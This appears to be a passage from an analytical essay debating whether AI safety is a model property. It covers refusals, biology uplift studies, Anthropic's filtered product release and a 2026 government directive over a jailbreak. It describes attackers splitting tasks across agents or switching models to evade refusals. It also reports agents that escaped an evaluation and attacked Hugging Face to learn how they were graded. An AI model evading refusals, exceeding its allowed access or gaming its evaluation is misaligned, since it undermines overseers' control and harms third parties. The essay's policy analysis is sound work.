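The context argument is strongest for emails, translations and ordinary programming, where harmful and harmless requests look the same. It is weaker when the user says what the work is for. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that ChatGPT refused when a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. The first request was recognisable as a smear campaign without any more information about the user.

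An attacker can often hide a project's purpose by asking for its parts separately, as the Russian-speaking malware developer did. This takes skill, because the attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how to put them together. Someone without that knowledge has to ask for the finished product, and a model can recognise and refuse that request. Refusals may therefore stop more people in fields where few attackers could assemble the parts themselves, including some beyond the teenagers and other casual adversaries discussed in the 2023 essay.

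Attackers are also changing how they use AI. In a study of 832 malicious actors, Anthropic found in 2026 that the use of AI for phishing had fallen by 8.6 per cent, while its use to identify valid accounts inside a compromised network had risen by 8.9 per cent. In most of the hacking operations in its September report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself. Narayanan and Kapoor assumed in 2025 that the model sees isolated tasks while the attacker's software holds the plan. An agent that runs much of an operation sees far more of the plan, so it has more information for deciding whether to refuse. However, Claude's refusals did not prevent those operations, and an attacker can still divide the work among several agents so that each sees only a fragment.

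## The case for safeguards in and around the model

Attackers' ability to hide a plan by dividing it up does not justify leaving safeguards out of the model. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's March 2024 essay, Cullen O'Keefe argued that it sometimes makes sense to put a safety measure in the model itself, while other measures belong in the system around the model or in the setting where people use it. O'Keefe thought that choosing well among these options takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling any of them out do not help.

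Narayanan and Kapoor did not rule out safeguards in the model, so O'Keefe's objection applies mainly to their title, which is more absolute than their text. The remaining dispute is about how much protection each safeguard gives, which depends on the kind of harm and who is attempting it.

### Novices and biology

Refusals may be especially valuable in biology. A single successful attack could kill many people, and a novice who cannot break a project into innocent-looking parts has to ask more revealing questions.

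In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much chatbots help novices with biology problems that need no laboratory. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on hard problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with chatbots and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with chatbots or with only the internet. Those with chatbots could consult several leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compare the answers.

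Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four task sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than with a novice directing them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

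That last figure supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about refusals, but not conclusively. Some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts. The participants were also solving test problems, not asking for a weapon, so a well-designed safeguard might correctly have let many of their questions through.

Having several models to choose from also helped the novices. If each of four models independently refused 80 per cent of a certain kind of question, all four would refuse only 41 per cent of those questions, and a novice who tried each in turn would get an answer to the other 59 per cent. Real refusals probably overlap more, because companies train against similar dangers, but a novice who can switch models is still limited only by the most permissive one.

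The accuracy result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well. *AI safety is not a model property* dismisses the alarm about pathogens partly because the information is "readily available on the internet". But people with hours to search did worse than people with chatbots, which suggests that availability isn't all that matters. Information on the internet can be useless to someone who doesn't know which paper to read or how to apply it. This makes an effective refusal more valuable, because it leaves a novice with a much poorer substitute.

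The same essay says that the hard parts of making a biological weapon are in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and chatbots. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

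So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Among chatbot users, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Chatbot users also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

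Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, which this report counts as filters, so filters cannot explain the low completion rates. The trial supports the view that laboratory work is the hard part, but it provides no evidence on how well filters work.

Both experiments used models that are well over a year old. In June 2026, Anthropic released new models and reported that they outperformed specialised biology models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The company was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough.

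Kapoor and Narayanan have softened their premise too. In their Knight Institute essay of May 2026, they grant that AI "may lower some information barriers" and rely instead on the difficulty of getting materials, equipment and practical know-how. This premise is easier to defend than the 2024 version, and it allows refusals to count as one obstacle among several.

### One model, two products

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) outlines one way to supply the context that a request lacks. Only verified users would receive answers that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. This is meant to reduce both wrongful refusals and wrongful answers. The proposal was only high-level, but a year later Anthropic was running something close to it.

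On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters diverted requests about cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software, and it came without the cybersecurity filters. A planned programme for vetted biologists would lift the biology filters but keep the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic said the filters on Fable intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on both products for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

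The two products have the same weights, so the difference in risk comes from the filters and the choice of customers. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that safety is not a property of the model alone, but it also shows that a company can supply some of the missing context by vetting its customers.

Fable's safeguards had a good record at launch. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another tester sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. Its protections included refusal training, filters and later analysis of usage for signs of misuse, and Anthropic singled out the filters as particularly important.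 Narayanan and colleagues left filters out of their 2023 argument, so Fable's record is weak evidence against what they said about refusal training.

Anthropic does not expect this to last. It thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and it aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch attackers before they operate at scale. Anthropic thus applies Narayanan and colleagues' reasoning about casual adversaries to skilled and well-funded attackers.

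### The directive of June 2026

Fable was on the market for three days before the US government intervened. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to report a jailbreak. At least five other companies also called. An official said the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both products down, and did not explain the threat.

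The written directive arrived at 5.21 p.m. and barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both products. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both down for everyone that night.

The government gave several reasons. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, Fortune (2026) reported. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns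 about Chinese access*, reported a further suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow, and the few software flaws it exposed as minor and already known. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over such findings, companies could hardly release new ones. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with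 the report's contents.

The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic was asking about marginal risk, meaning what the jailbreak added to the tools attackers already had. Sacks was objecting to how the company had responded to a warning, and a company can respond badly even to a minor flaw. Anthropic has the stronger case on marginal risk. Fable once wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and they do not address the suspicion about Mythos.

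Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let over 100 American companies and federal agencies return to Mythos in late June. Fable came back worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. It also began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The proposed scale measures how much more an attacker can do with a jailbreak than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

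The directive fits Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of an extraordinary intervention well. Officials acted on a harm they anticipated, and the burden fell on a company and its customers rather than on attackers. The officials also relied on a power that the Commerce Department had never used, according to an export control expert Reuters consulted. Other specialists doubted that the power covered models that people use remotely.

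The episode also showed a limit of verified access. Anthropic could vet a few organisations closely, but it could not even establish the nationality of hundreds of millions of users. For most people, the filters still have to rely on the request alone.

### How much time a restriction buys

The administration accepted Fable because of its filters, but Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that this approach will never work for open-source models. Whoever runs such a model can leave the filter out. Once an open-weight model matches Fable, Fable's safeguards will have delayed misuse without preventing it.

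Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about AI's slow effect on jobs but is much more worried about its dangers. He argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers don't foresee some of its risks, and he points to cybersecurity and biology. By calling AI abnormal, he implies that governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He did not specify the restrictions, so Kapoor and Narayanan worked out what effective ones would involve.

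In their Knight Institute reply, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and inspections, and has been possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and its main techniques are public. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones, and it would have to restrict more as the technology advanced. They note that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software through export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government eventually backed down, and encryption became the basis of online commerce.

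Narayanan and Kapoor also consider restriction brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If a breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train, the protection could fail all at once in a society that had not prepared. They would rather build resilience through the downstream defences they have long recommended.

The case for safeguards depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and the gap varies with the task. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws as Fable had in the Amazon report. But Anthropic also said no other model matched Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting flaws in general.

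Anthropic gave selected defenders a preview version of Mythos in April 2026. Rescorla puts the historical lag of the best Chinese models at six months to a year. If open-weight models trail by the same amount, one with similar abilities to Mythos would appear between October 2026 and April 2027. A large software company can repair many flaws in that time, but a hospital with old equipment and few technical staff may repair hardly any. A new law on screening DNA orders could easily take longer than that.

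The value of delay depends on how defenders use the time, and Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They grant that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also concede that attackers, unlike businesses, do not have to wait for an organisation to adopt a new tool. They acknowledge that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early years of internet worms.

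Narayanan and Kapoor mainly worry that governments will restrict models instead of preparing. Yet they call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming", which supports Thompson's case. If the money for resilience never comes, a few months of restriction may be most of the protection people get. A company's filters on its own product are a less troubling way to gain those months than a government ban, because they require no emergency powers.

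### Harm without a malicious user

The disputes over biology, Fable and open-weight models all concern people who misuse AI. In 2023, Narayanan and colleagues treated rogue AI, meaning systems that act against their developers' wishes, as a moot question. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an evaluation and attacked the platform to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, so they had no harmful request to refuse.

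That September, Kapoor and Narayanan listed what they had got wrong in their 2025 essay. They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

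Narayanan and Kapoor expect additional spending on AI control (security measures for AI agents) to achieve more than additional spending on alignment, and they did not conclude that alignment should become the main defence. They think known control methods would have prevented the break-in. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

Many AI safety researchers see such incidents mainly as a failure of alignment, and expect worse ones as agents learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were poor at hiding their traces. That is less reassuring if later agents get better at hiding them. Control also works only if companies apply it, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree with security practitioners that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately.
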